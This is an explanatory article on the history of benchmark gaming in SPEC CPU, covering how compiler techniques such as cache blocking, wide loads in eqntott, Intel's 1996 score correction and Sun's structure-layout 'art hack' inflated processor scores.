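# Benchmark gaming in computing history: how compilers inflated SPEC CPU scores, and what it implies for AI evaluation

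## What does a SPEC CPU score measure, and how can a compiler change it?

SPEC CPU is the computer industry's standard test of processor speed. It runs a set of programs, most of them adapted from real software such as a chess engine or an ocean model, and converts their running times into a score. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium in which computer makers do most of the work, released the first version in 1989 and the current one, SPEC CPU 2026, in May 2026.

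SPEC CPU is a benchmark, a fixed, shared test whose score people use to compare products or systems. Unusually, SPEC distributes it as source code, the text that programmers write, which a compiler must translate into instructions before a processor can run it. The same source code has many correct translations, and some run much faster than others. A company can therefore raise its score by building a faster machine or by improving its compiler. Since 1989, several companies have changed their compilers in ways that raised their scores but did little for any other program. This is benchmark gaming, which means raising a benchmark score without raising, to a similar degree, the ability that people take the score to measure. Developers of AI models also compete on published scores from shared tests, so their scores are open to the same doubt.

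### Why the workstation makers founded SPEC

In the 1980s computer makers liked to state speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. These figures were hard to compare across processors, because one instruction on one processor can do the work of several on another. Dixit, in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, written at IBM in the early 1990s, likened such comparisons to comparing Latin and Greek. Makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, preferred "VAX MIPS", which gave a machine's speed as a multiple of that of the VAX-11/780, a well-known minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation. The problem with this measure, according to Case in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, was that nobody had standardised or controlled the set of programs used to make the comparison.

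The public alternatives were small test programs such as Whetstone, Linpack and Dhrystone, which dated from 1976 to 1984. Linpack worked on a 100-by-100 table of numbers, a large problem when its author wrote it. By the late 1980s these programs fitted entirely into the cache, the small, fast memory beside the processor, and ran so quickly that ordinary clocks could hardly time them. By then, compiler tricks could also easily inflate their scores.

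Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems, Sun Microsystems and the trade paper *E. E. Times* founded SPEC in October 1988. John Mashey, one of the founders, recalled for SPEC's thirtieth anniversary that performance engineers "were just so sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks." SPEC's first suite, now known as SPEC89, came out a year later with ten programs. Four worked mainly with integers (whole numbers) and six with floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part and which scientific computing relies on. The organisers looked for programs in everyday use and included the GNU C compiler and the circuit simulator Spice.

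SPEC had little choice but to distribute its benchmarks as source code, because the founders' machines used different processors and a program compiled for one would not run on another. Engineers from the member companies met for five-day "bench-a-thons" to get the same code running on everyone's hardware. Case contrasts this with BAPCo, a separate PC benchmarking organisation modelled on SPEC, which could distribute compiled programs because all PCs then shared one processor architecture.

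The choice made every SPEC score a joint measurement of processor, memory and compiler. SPEC has never treated this as a defect, and its overview of the 2026 suites states that the dependence on all three is intentional. Dixit rejected the complaint that speed gained through software is cheating, arguing that customers always experience the hardware and software together and that SPEC wanted to push vendors towards better compilers. *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, a review on the hardware news site ServeTheHome, describes the result as "as much a benchmark of compilers as it is of hardware".

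### From running times to one score

For each program, SPEC divides a fixed reference machine's run time by the tested machine's run time to get the SPECratio. In SPEC89, the reference machine was the VAX-11/780, which took 1,481.5 seconds to run the gcc program, so a workstation that finished in 100 seconds earned a SPECratio of 14.8.

To combine the SPECratios into one score, SPEC takes their geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n numbers:

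G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

In Dixit's example, the six ratios 24.8, 25.0, 24.4, 28.7, 26.2 and 27.6 have a geometric mean of 26.1. With this average, the choice of reference machine does not affect how any two computers compare, because a different machine would multiply a given program's ratio by the same constant for every computer tested. Dixit also lists as advantages that each program carries the same weight and that the score is "relatively immune" to swings on a single program.

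How immune is easy to work out. Suppose a new compiler makes the first program run s times faster and leaves the others alone. Then r₁ becomes s × r₁, and the new score is

G′ = (s × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) = s^(1/n) × G

Making one of n programs s times faster multiplies the overall score by s^(1/n). In SPEC89, a fivefold gain on one of the ten programs multiplies the overall score by 5^(1/10), or 1.17. The six floating-point programs had their own official score from 1991, and the same gain on one of them multiplies that score by 5^(1/6), or 1.31. Case reports a gain at least that large for matrix300, one of the six.

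| Speed-up of one program | Total of 6 programs | Total of 10 programs | Total of 14 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +12% | +7% | +5% |
| 5 times | +31% | +17% | +12% |
| 10 times | +47% | +26% | +18% |

The geometric mean dampens outliers, as Dixit wrote. If all ten ratios stood at 10 and one jumped to 50, the geometric mean would rise by 17 percent, compared with 40 percent for the arithmetic mean. But a 17 percent gain could still put a company ahead of a rival that had led by a few percent.

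The formula also does not account for how long a program runs or how much code it has. On the VAX, the ten SPEC89 programs took about 67,000 seconds in all, and the shortest, eqntott, took 1,100. Making eqntott five times faster would have cut the total running time by little more than 1 percent but raised the SPEC score by 17 percent. Making Spice five times faster would have raised the score by the same amount, although Spice ran for almost 24,000 seconds. The sensible way to raise the score is therefore to work on whichever program is easiest to speed up.

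### What a compiler can change

Four techniques recur in the history of SPEC, and none of them is exotic.

The simplest way for a compiler to change the score is to remove code whose result the program never uses, which engineers call dead code elimination. SPEC's documentation gives the extreme case of a benchmark that only runs a loop a billion times. A compiler may delete the loop if it has no effect on the output, and the program then finishes "a billion times faster" than with a compiler that left the loop in. SPEC therefore requires its programs to print answers, which its tools compare with the expected ones.

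Loop unrolling reduces the overhead of checking whether a loop has finished. A loop that adds up 1,000 numbers normally checks after each addition. If the compiler writes out four additions in a row before each check, the loop needs only 250 checks, and the processor has more chances to overlap the additions.

Reordering loops can bring much larger gains, because fetching a number from main memory takes far longer than doing arithmetic on it. Suppose a program stores a big table column by column but reads it row by row, so that each read is far away in memory from the last. If the compiler swaps the inner and outer loops, the program reads neighbouring numbers in sequence, and most of them are already in the cache. A more elaborate version splits the table into blocks that fit in the cache and finishes each block before fetching the next.

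The fourth technique, SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), processes several small values with one instruction. A pixel's brightness fits in 8 bits, and many processors have registers (storage slots inside the processor) that hold 128 bits or more. One instruction can therefore add sixteen pairs of pixel values, where ordinary code would need sixteen instructions.

All four help many ordinary programs, and the SPEC run rules, the published conditions for producing and reporting a score, cite loop unrolling as a typical example of a broadly useful optimisation. The compiler's difficulty is deciding when a change is safe and when it makes the program faster. Unrolling a loop that runs only twice wastes effort, and swapping two loops may change the answer. A compiler writer who has the benchmark's source code knows in advance how often its loops run and how large its tables are, but doesn't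 have this information about a customer's program.

Users control these techniques through the compiler's settings, and SPEC reports two scores that differ in how the tester may choose those settings. For a *base* score, the tester must use the same compiler and settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, apart from a few exceptions that a program needs to run at all. For a *peak* score, the tester may choose the settings separately for each program. The difference can be slight. In a result that SPEC (2026) published for a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer for hobbyists, the base score was 4.80 and the peak score 4.89.

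### SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC has replaced the programs several times since 1989, most recently on 5 May 2026. SPEC (2026) selected 38 applications from more than 70 candidates and turned them into 52 benchmarks, nine more than the 2017 version had. They include two C compilers, a Python interpreter, the SQLite database, the chess engine Stockfish, a machine translation system, and simulations of oceans, spiking neurons and nuclear reactors. The benchmarks contain about 16.7 million lines of source code, more than twice the earlier total. The reference machine is now a Lenovo server with an Ampere processor.

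There is no single overall score any more. The 52 benchmarks form four suites, each with its own base and peak score:

| Suite | Benchmarks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SPECspeed Integer | 13 | time to finish one copy of each program |
| SPECspeed Floating Point | 13 | time to finish one copy of each program |
| SPECrate Integer | 14 | throughput with many copies at once |
| SPECrate Floating Point | 12 | throughput with many copies at once |

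For the rate suites, SPEC multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. For example, the reference machine runs one copy of an Othello program in 638 seconds. A machine that runs four copies in 295 seconds scores 4 × 638 / 295, or about 8.65.

To make the programs behave identically everywhere, the committee removed code written for particular processors, replaced true random numbers with a repeatable sequence, and checked that every combination of machine and compiler it tried gave the same answers within a set tolerance (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SPEC CPU*). These steps keep the amount of work constant across machines, but they don't hold the compiler constant, and SPEC doesn't want them to.

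In the week of the release, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared SPECrate results from versions 20 and 22 of LLVM, a free compiler that many companies use, on the same three computers, with Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors. With the newer version, the integer base scores, which were unofficial estimates, rose by about 4 percent on the Intel machine, 5 to 6 percent on the AMD machine and 6 to 6.5 percent on the Nvidia machine. Most of the fourteen programs ran at nearly the same speed as before, but sealcrypto, which searches encrypted data without decrypting it, became 63, 90 and 129 percent faster on the three machines. By the s^(1/n) rule, sealcrypto alone should have added 3.6, 4.7 and 6.1 percent to the overall scores, which is nearly all of the improvement.

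None of this suggests foul play. ServeTheHome could not tell which of LLVM's dozens of changes had sped up sealcrypto, and the change may well help other encryption software. But a buyer who took "6 percent faster" to apply to programs in general would have been wrong about most of the fourteen. Sealcrypto's small size may also matter. Madhav and colleagues found that the benchmark run exercises about 5,000 lines of it, against 326,000 for gcc, yet the two count equally toward the overall score. Small size doesn't guarantee a gain, since the Othello program is just as compact and slowed down by 3 percent on the AMD machine.

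Lin and Li (2026), in *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, found that compilers also affect a lower-level measure, the number of instructions a processor completes per clock cycle. Changing only the compiler version could halve or nearly double this number on individual programs. Researchers often use it to judge a processor's design, but it also depends on the compiler. It is not a direct measure of speed, since a better compiler may need fewer instructions to do the same work.

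### Who runs the tests and who uses the scores

SPEC sells the benchmark suites, at $3,000 for a new commercial customer, but testers run them on their own machines with compilers they supply. Most users never publish a score, because the great majority, according to Madhav and colleagues, use the programs for research into processors and compilers. The official results come mainly from companies with products to sell. In 1992, the SPEC newsletter already consisted of results that vendors had submitted. SPEC encourages review by its committee before publication but does not require it. Its run rules state that there is no independent auditor and that SPEC assumes the tester is honest.

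Server buyers have used SPEC CPU as a standard point of reference for 37 years, and marketing departments cite its scores to them. In September 2026 AMD announced that a 96-core version of its new Venice server chip was around 20 percent faster than Nvidia's 88-core Vera on the SPECrate Integer suite of 2026. Tom's Hardware warned in *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* that AMD had combined data from different sources, in some cases with different major versions of the GCC compiler. It is unknown how much of the 20 percent lead this explains. The LLVM upgrade improved results by up to 6.5 percent on a single machine, so the compiler mismatch could explain part of the lead without explaining all of it.

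AMD, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Arm and others sit on the committee that develops SPEC CPU, and several of these companies write their own compilers. Developing a new processor takes years and a very large investment, but a new compiler version can raise the scores of machines already on sale. Compiler writers also have the source code of every test program.

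## How did compilers inflate the first SPEC scores?

In late 1991 SPEC published two sets of SPEC89 results for the same IBM workstation, the Powerstation 550, one with an old compiler and one with a new one. Eight of the ten programs ran at about the same speed with both, but matrix300 ran more than nine times faster with the new compiler. Four years later, an Intel compiler more than doubled the speed of another SPEC program, eqntott, but Intel then had to retract part of the gain because the faster code was incorrect.

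In both matrix300 and eqntott, a few lines of source code took up most of the running time. The compiler work that sped up matrix300 was also useful for many other programs, but the work on eqntott was useful for far fewer.

### Why matrix300 was an easy target

Matrix300 multiplied matrices, which are tables of numbers, with 300 rows and 300 columns. According to the textbook supplement *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, SPEC had included it to exercise the computer's memory system, because matrices of that size did not fit in the caches of the day. But *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite*, by Gee, Hill and colleagues, reports that the program spent about 99 percent of its running time in one short stretch of instructions, known as a kernel. Compiler writers could therefore speed up nearly the whole benchmark by optimizing that kernel.

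To find one entry of the product C, the program takes a row of the first matrix, A, and a column of the second, B. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the 300 results:

C[i][j] = A[i][1] × B[1][j] + A[i][2] × B[2][j] + … + A[i][300] × B[300][j]

The product has 90,000 entries, and computing it takes 27 million multiplications and about as many additions. At 8 bytes per number, each matrix occupies 720,000 bytes. Dixit's tables list a 64-kilobyte data cache for the Powerstation 550, which could hold less than a tenth of one matrix.

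### How cache blocking works

Suppose the program works out C one row at a time. For the first row of C it needs one row of A, which takes up only 2,400 bytes and can stay in the cache. It also needs every column of B. As the program goes through B, each new column pushes older ones out of the cache, and by the time it starts the second row of C, the first columns of B are gone. It has to fetch all of B from main memory again for each of the 300 rows:

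300 × 720,000 bytes = 216 million bytes

Blocking avoids most of these fetches by changing the order of the work. Lam, Rothberg and Wolf, in *The Cache Performance and Optimization of Blocked Algorithms*, describe the principle: the program operates on small submatrices, or blocks, instead of entire rows and columns, and reuses each block while it is in the cache. For matrix300, one can cut each matrix into 36 blocks of 50 by 50 numbers, six across and six down. A block takes up 20,000 bytes, so one block from each of the three matrices takes up 60,000 bytes and just fits in the 550's cache. The program then goes through these steps:

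1. Pick a block of C and set all its entries to zero.
2. Fetch the first block from the matching strip of A and the first from the matching strip of B. Multiply them as if they were two small matrices, and add the result to the block of C.
3. Repeat step 2 with the second pair of blocks, then the third, up to the sixth.
4. Write the finished block of C to memory and move on to the next.

Each entry of C still receives the same 300 products, in the same order. The saving comes from step 2, where the program fetches 5,000 numbers and does 125,000 multiplications with them, using each number 50 times before discarding it.

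Each of the 36 blocks of C needs six pairs of blocks, and each pair is 40,000 bytes, so the program reads 36 × 6 × 40,000 = 8.64 million bytes.

| Memory traffic, in millions of bytes | Row by row | In blocks of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 0.72 | 4.32 |
| Reading B | 216.00 | 4.32 |
| Writing C | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total | 217.44 | 9.36 |

Blocking makes the program read A six times instead of once, but it reads B six times instead of 300. The total falls by a factor of 23, which shows why the order of the work matters so much. The count is idealised because real memory delivers several neighbouring numbers at a time and caches sometimes throw out data too early.

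Bigger blocks save more traffic, as long as three of them fit in the cache. According to the lecture notes *Matrix-Matrix multiplication*, if the cache holds M numbers, a block can have at most √(M/3) numbers on each side. The limit was 52 for the 550, whose cache held 8,192 numbers, and would be only 18 for a cache of 8 kilobytes. A compiler therefore has to take the machine's cache size into account to block a loop well.

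The processor still does 27 million multiplications after blocking, so the running time cannot fall by as much as the memory traffic does. How much it falls depends on how long the processor spent waiting for data without blocking.

### What blocking did to the scores

The best-known tool for this job was KAP, a preprocessor from Kuck & Associates. It rewrote source code before the compiler translated it, and could restructure the loops of a Fortran program automatically. Case put the gains on matrix300 at a factor of five or more and attributed them mainly to KAP. Slater (1992) wrote in *The Trouble with Benchmarks* that KAP used supercomputer techniques and could speed up matrix300 by as much as ten times. Several computer makers bought this kind of technology or developed their own.

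On the Powerstation 550 with the enhanced compiler, matrix300 ran 729.8 times faster than on the VAX, the reference machine, finishing in about six seconds instead of 75 minutes. The other nine programs ran between about 30 and 140 times faster. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* says that a user who expected a 700-fold gain "would likely be very disappointed".

Besides matrix300, only nasa7 gained from the enhanced compiler. One of nasa7's seven kernels was also a matrix multiplication. The testers had to switch on the blocking with special compiler settings, which they used only for these two programs. The enhanced compiler made essentially no difference to the other programs, which included the compiler gcc and the circuit simulator Spice.

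By the s^(1/n) rule, a ninefold gain on one of the ten programs raises the overall SPEC89 score by 25 percent. If that program is one of the six floating-point programs, the gain also raises the floating-point score by 44 percent. Dixit lists a floating-point score of 123.0 for the 550. If matrix300 had a ratio of about 730 in that score, the other five programs had a geometric mean of about 86.

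Matrix300's second weakness was that its input data were constants in the program text, which made them available to the compiler. A compiler that reads "x = 2" and "y = 3" can replace x × y with 6, so the finished program doesn't need to do the multiplication. Case pointed out that an aggressive compiler could do this throughout matrix300 and remove most of its work. That would be unrealistic, because the compiler of an ordinary program doesn't have the user's data. He described this as a flaw in the benchmark and did not accuse any company of having used it. For SPEC92, SPEC moved the input data of all programs into separate files.

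### What happened when SPEC dropped matrix300

SPEC left matrix300 out of the SPEC92 suites, which it released in January 1992. Floating-point scores fell sharply, but by very different amounts. Dixit's tables allow a comparison for the same models:

| Workstation | SPECfp89 | SPECfp92 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM POWERstation 560 | 143.6 | 85.5 | −40% |
| HP 9000/750 | 116.1 | 75.0 | −35% |
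| SGI Crimson | 77.8 | 61.5 | −21% |
| Sun SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% |
| DECstation 5000/240 | 35.8 | 29.9 | −16% |

The integer scores of the IBM and Sun machines hardly moved. IBM's fell from 43.8 to 42.1, and Sun's rose from 21.7 to 21.8.

Matrix300 can't explain all of IBM's 40 percent drop, because SPEC also added nine floating-point programs at the same time. Sun's result gives a rough idea of the new programs' effect alone. According to Slater, Sun had never managed as big a boost on matrix300 as its competitors, yet its score still fell by 17 percent. If the new programs also lowered IBM's score by 17 percent, something else must have lowered what remained by another 28 percent. Removing a ninefold gain on one of six programs would lower a score by 31 percent, which is close. This estimate assumes that the new programs lowered both companies' scores by the same proportion,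 which they may not have done. But it suggests that matrix300 accounts for most of the difference between the two companies' drops.

A buyer comparing the two machines would have seen IBM's do floating-point work 5.2 times as fast as Sun's on SPEC89, but only 3.8 times as fast on SPEC92.

Vendors were slow to give up their higher SPEC89 scores. Slater complained in May 1992 that IBM's press releases still highlighted a combined SPEC89 score of 100.3 for its top system. The same machine scored 93.6 on the new floating-point suite and less than 50 on integer programs. Slater praised Sun for quoting only SPEC92 scores for its new SPARCstation 10, but noted that the new suite also made Sun look better against its rivals. Four months later, Case found that SPEC89 scores were still popular with vendors because they were usually higher.

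### The loop inside eqntott

SPEC kept eqntott from the 1989 suite for SPEC92. It was a working tool from the University of California, Berkeley, with about 3,500 lines of code. Circuit designers used it to turn logical equations into truth tables, which list a circuit's output for each combination of inputs. The program mainly did sorting, and sorting programs spend much of their time comparing items.

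In eqntott, a short function called cmppt() made these comparisons. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, reported measurements in which it took up 79 to 85 percent of the program's running time. In condensed form, the function does this:

```
for each position i:
    x = a[i];  if x is 2, change x to 0
    y = b[i];  if y is 2, change y to 0
    if x and y differ:
        return -1 if x is smaller, otherwise return 1
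return 0
```

The function compares two rows of numbers, a and b, position by position, treating any 2 as a 0, and stops at the first difference. It returns 0 for the rows 0, 2, 1 and 0, 0, 1 because it treats them as equal. For 0, 1, 0 and 0, 2, 1, it stops at the second position and returns 1.

Weicker, who represented Siemens Nixdorf in SPEC, explained that fetching the numbers from memory took the largest share of the time and the "if" tests took most of the rest. Tests are slow because a processor starts on later instructions before it has finished the current one, and a test can force it to discard that work. The numbers were also only 16 bits long, while most processors of the time worked best on 32 bits.

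When SPEC carried eqntott over to SPEC92, it knew that the program spent most of its time in one loop. In 1989 the loop had looked hard to optimise, and a trick that would trivialise it had seemed unlikely. But Weicker wrote that compiler authors "can become very creative" once a program becomes a benchmark.

### How compilers sped up eqntott

Several compilers unrolled the loop, which Weicker called a fairly common technique that helps most programs with loops.

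Some compilers also rearranged the tests. The original code tests whether x is 2, whether y is 2, and whether the two differ, even when x and y are equal. A compiler can instead test whether x equals y right after loading them from memory and, if they match, move on to the next position. This replaces three tests with one whenever the numbers match. The answer stays the same because equal numbers are still equal after every 2 has become a 0.

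The extra test saves a lot of time if most pairs match and just adds work if most differ. The source code doesn't show which is the case, but measurements from a trial run do.

The third optimisation made the biggest difference in Intel's case. Instead of fetching one 16-bit number at a time, the compiler had the program fetch two with a 32-bit load, or four with a 64-bit load where the processor allowed it, and compare them as a group. If two groups were identical, the program could skip ahead. It had to compare the numbers one by one only when the groups differed.

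To compare eight matching positions in a row, the original loop needs 16 loads and 24 tests, not counting the end-of-loop checks. With 64-bit loads and the early equality test, it needs only 4 loads and 2 tests. The method resembles SIMD but uses ordinary instructions.

Weicker considered wide loads legitimate if the compiler writer implemented them properly. He added that they help only programs with this kind of data and certainly helped eqntott more than most.

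### Intel's correction of January 1996

In a newsgroup post, *EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers*, Glew (1995) wrote that he was the first at Intel to program the trick, at his boss's suggestion, and that Intel later learned Digital had already used it in published SPEC results. Digital had a strong reason to use it, because its early Alpha processors could not fetch data smaller than a full word, which made 16-bit numbers slow to handle.

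In the autumn of 1995, Intel's SPECint92 scores rose steeply on processors that were already on sale. Glew quoted a poster who had heard that the Pentium had gone from 155 to 190, an increase of 23 percent. Critics in the newsgroups accused Intel of having "hacked" its compiler. The new 200 MHz Pentium Pro also did very well, with an overall SPECint92 score of 366.0 (SPEC, 1995). It finished eqntott in 1.3 seconds, 846 times faster than the VAX.

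On 5 January 1996, Intel (1996) announced that these scores were about 10 percent too high. It blamed a bug in the beta (pre-release) version of its compiler. The error affected results reported since September for Pentium processors of 100 MHz and above, and since its November launch for the Pentium Pro. Fred Pollack, a senior Intel engineer, said the company was "embarrassed and truly sorry". Intel promised corrected scores within ten days.

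The same statement gives the size of the whole eqntott optimisation: it had raised SPECint92 by 15 to 18 percent. SPECint92 combines six programs, so the s^(1/n) rule shows how much faster eqntott itself must have become. If the overall score rose by a factor of 1.15, then s^(1/6) = 1.15, and s is 1.15 multiplied by itself six times:

1.15⁶ ≈ 2.3 and 1.18⁶ ≈ 2.7

Intel's compiler had therefore made eqntott run 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast. The bug's share follows in the same way. An overstatement of 10 percent corresponds to a factor of 1.10⁶, or about 1.8, on eqntott. That leaves a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5 for the part of the optimisation that worked correctly. For the 200 MHz Pentium Pro, Intel's percentages imply roughly the following:

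| Code for eqntott | Speed of eqntott | SPECint92 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the optimisation | 1 | 310 to 318 |
| With a correct version | 1.3 to 1.5 | about 333 |
| With the faulty version, as published | 2.3 to 2.7 | 366 |

More than half of the gain, then, came from incorrectly compiled code. Microprocessor Report's *Intel Rolls Out Pentiums at 150, 166 MHz*, a news roundup of 22 January 1996, reported that the bug had removed operations that eqntott required. Intel did not notice at first because the program still printed the correct answer.

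SPEC's output check is supposed to catch this kind of error, but it missed this one because it can only test a program on the input that SPEC supplies. Cliff Click, a compiler researcher at Motorola, explained how this happened in a newsgroup discussion that SPEC founder John Mashey quoted in January 1996. If a compiler got the grouping of numbers wrong, the compiled program could leave the comparison loop too early and still produce the same final result on SPEC's input. Leaving early also saved time, which improved the score. According to Microprocessor Report, the same code could have given wrong results with other data.

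Motorola, which made competing processors, found the error after noticing that Intel's eqntott score looked suspiciously high. Intel gave it the compiled program to inspect. Six months later, Glew insisted that the cause had been "really and truly" a compiler bug. Microprocessor Report also thought the error was inadvertent, and nothing in the record contradicts this. But Intel had added the optimisation itself to the compiler on purpose.

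Intel had already said in its Pentium Pro performance brief that it included some of the eqntott optimisations to allow a fair comparison with vendors who used the same ones. This was reasonable, because if Digital's scores had included the trick and Intel's had not, part of the difference between the processors' scores would have come from the compilers. Microprocessor Report confirmed that major vendors widely tuned their compilers to particular benchmarks. Intel also acknowledged in the brief that eqntott gained far more than expected and that the optimisation seemed to help its own processors more than others. It urged customers to use the newer SPEC95 suite, which no longer contained eqntott.

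The argument about fairness explains why a company would copy a rival's optimisation, but not why a buyer should care about a score that includes it. When every vendor adds the same trick, the ranking may become fairer while all the scores become worse measures of how fast ordinary programs run. In this case the trick also distorted the ranking, since by Intel's own account it helped some processors more than others.

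### Which gains reached other programs?

Cache blocking remained in use long after matrix300. *The MOMMS Family of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Smith and van de Geijn, 2019) states that one blocked method, Goto's algorithm, had guided practical matrix multiplication on processors for almost two decades. It refines the scheme described above by keeping a block of one matrix in one level of the cache and a strip of the other matrix in the next. Case had already called blocking an important advance in compiler technology in 1992. He complained that matrix300 had too much weight in the overall score, which exaggerated how much blocking would help real applications, but he did not think the gains were illegitimate.

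A customer who bought a Powerstation 550 in 1991 to run Spice still got nothing from blocking, which helps programs that go through large matrices repeatedly. Only two of the ten SPEC89 programs did this enough to benefit, so blocking inflated the benchmark score even though it was a real and useful improvement.

Opinions about eqntott were more divided. Glew called the wide loads a general-purpose optimisation, useful to any program that handles long lists of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. He thought Intel had happened on a technique that had a dramatic effect on a single benchmark, and he did not feel at all guilty about it. He considered some of Intel's earlier work on eqntott, which rearranged the "if" tests, "a lot dirtier", because only measurements from a trial run could justify the change. When asked, he admitted that Microsoft Word probably wouldn't run faster, at least not right away.

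Click (1995) supported part of this defence, although he worked for a competitor. He pointed out that image-processing software also works through long rows of small numbers, because every pixel is a byte. But he objected to how compilers applied the technique. A general version was hard to write, so to be safe, compilers usually applied it only to code that closely matched eqntott. Mashey had the same impression from what he had seen. He did not object to a compiler that sped up eqntott along with plenty of other code, as had happened with matrix300, but he believed that vendors had aimed "very precise recognizers" at this one program.

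Microprocessor Report's account of Intel's compiler fits this description. Intel had modified the compiler to look for certain unique sequences in eqntott and replace them with hand-optimised instructions. The newsletter considered this legal under SPEC's rules, although the rules that Weicker quoted already barred software designed specifically for a SPEC program.

Mashey worked for Silicon Graphics and Click for Motorola, so both had a commercial interest, as did Glew. Despite their tone, all three accepted that processing several small numbers at once is useful, and compilers now routinely use SIMD instructions to do this. They disagreed about whether the compilers of 1995 applied the idea to much besides eqntott. A Digital engineer quoted by Glew said that several SPECint92 programs contained suitable loops, but that eqntott was the one whose performance "exploded". This and the pattern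 matching that Microprocessor Report described make it likely that most of the benefit was limited to the benchmark.

The eqntott optimisation was also harder for SPEC to contain because it worked by recognising a pattern in the code. IBM's testers had needed special settings to speed up matrix300, and base scores are meant to exclude such settings. Intel's compiler needed none for eqntott. In the Pentium Pro result, eqntott ran 786 times faster than the VAX under the base rules, almost as fast as in the peak result.

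SPEC had already replaced the integer suite by the time Intel issued its correction. Weicker wrote in December 1995 that SPEC had reserved the right to remove a compromised program from a suite, and that it might have removed eqntott if SPEC95 had not been about to appear.

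## Did larger and more realistic test programs stop the inflation?

After matrix300 and eqntott, SPEC looked for larger programs that people used in their work. It replaced the 1992 suites with SPEC95, followed by CPU2000, CPU2006 and CPU2017. Real programs made scores much harder to inflate, but they did not stop the inflation. In each of the last three suites, compiler writers found at least one program they could speed up with a technique that did little for most other software.

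### How SPEC chose the programs for CPU2000

In *SPEC CPU2000*, Henning (2000), an engineer at the computer maker Compaq, gave an insider's account of the selection. In February 1999 the committee was testing 34 candidate programs on machines from seven companies, and only 19 ran correctly on all of the machines. The finished suite had 26 programs, 12 for integer and 14 for floating-point work.

Committee members chose the programs by vote. Programs with many users or with results in scientific journals tended to gain votes, and those that looked like code fragments rather than complete applications tended to lose them. The members worked for competing companies, but Henning thought they could do little to favour their employers, because they did not know how a candidate program would run on a rival's unreleased machines and compilers. For the same reason, they could not know which program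 a future compiler would speed up the most.

Some of the winners were still very small. The gcc benchmark had 193,000 lines of code and a 3D graphics library had 82,000, but the neural network program art had 1,200 and the water simulation swim had only 400. Each program counted equally within its suite.

John McCalpin, an IBM performance specialist and former professor of ocean modelling, also doubted that the floating-point programs were realistic. After asking colleagues about them, he concluded that six of the fourteen were definitely not representative of what people bought computers to run, and he could not judge another four.

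### How Sun's compiler sped up art

In April 2001 Sun tested a Blade 1000 workstation with a 900 MHz processor. SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for this machine lists SPECratios of 973 with base settings and 1,152 with peak settings for art, one of the suite's fourteen programs. The reference machine scores 100. In November Sun tested a newer Blade 1000, also at 900 MHz. SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for that model lists 8,176 for art and no more than 1,775 for any of the other thirteen programs.

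Compiler engineers came to call the trick behind such jumps the "art hack". In a 2007 discussion, pinskia (2007), in *reorder class data members to minimize space waste*, a developer of the free compiler GCC, defined it as changing an "array of structs to struct of arrays". A struct is a record that groups several values, such as the numbers that describe one neuron in a network. A program with many neurons normally stores one complete record after another. The compiler instead stores the first value of every record together, then the second value of every record, and so on:

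```
before:   a1 b1 c1 d1    a2 b2 c2 d2    a3 b3 c3 d3   ...
after:    a1 a2 a3 ...   b1 b2 b3 ...   c1 c2 c3 ...   d1 d2 d3 ...
```

This helps because processors fetch data in chunks, often of 64 bytes. Suppose each record holds eight 8-byte numbers, and a loop reads only the first number in each of 10,000 records. With the original layout, the processor has to fetch all 640,000 bytes to use 80,000 of them. With the new layout, the loop does the same arithmetic, but the processor fetches only the 80,000 bytes the loop needs, and more of the data fits in the cache.

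Sun's own documentation points to the same technique. Its descriptions of compiler settings, published by SPEC (2003), mention a "data layout program transformation" under one version of a setting called -Amemopt. Sun's testers had already used -Amemopt for art in June 2001, on a 750 MHz server. SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* for that server lists art at 774 with base settings and 1,912 with peak settings. By November, art no longer needed its own settings, so the full gain also counted towards the base score.

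McCalpin put the gain on art at 7.1 times (8,176 divided by 1,152). Not all of this came from the compiler, because the November workstation also had a revised processor, and swim ran 2.9 times as fast on it as in April. The June server gives a cleaner comparison, since both figures come from the same machine and compiler version. Its gain was 2.5 times, although the peak run also used several other settings. If the compiler alone made art between 2.5 and 7.1 times as fast, the s^(1/n) rule implies that it raised the floating-point score by 7 to 15 percent.

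### How many other programs gained from a new data layout?

Chakrabarti and Chow, who worked for the compiler company PathScale, built the same kind of optimisation into their own compiler. In *Structure Layout Optimizations in the Open64 Compiler*, they report that it made art between 45 and 169 percent faster on the five systems they tested. Only three programs in CPU2000 and CPU2006 gained noticeably: art, mcf (route planning) and libquantum (quantum computer simulation).

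The main reason is safety. A programmer may have written code that relies on the original order of the values, for example by calculating one value's memory address from another's. The compiler therefore has to examine the whole program and leave a record unchanged if any code relies on its order. It also has to find loops that use some values much more than others, since otherwise the new layout brings no benefit.

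Chakrabarti and Chow acknowledged that most programs offer no opportunity for the optimisation, but they called it indispensable in a modern compiler because the gains can be large where it applies. Sun's version may have helped slightly more programs. Sun's testers also used -Amemopt for equake, an earthquake simulation, which ran 1.8 times as fast with peak settings as with base settings on the June server. But equake, like art, had only about 1,200 lines of code.

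GCC's developers were less keen on the art hack. In a mailing-list exchange with Bonzini, one of them wrote that GCC contained something similar but did not enable it at any optimisation level. The same exchange mentions other GCC optimisations inspired by SPEC programs, so free compiler developers were watching the benchmarks too.

A programmer who knows about the problem can also rearrange the records by hand. *Practical Structure Layout Optimization and Advice*, by Hundt, Mannarswamy and Chakrabarti at Hewlett-Packard, combines automatic rearrangement with a tool that advises programmers on better layouts. Customers can use this advice, but SPEC testers can't because they have to leave the source code unchanged.

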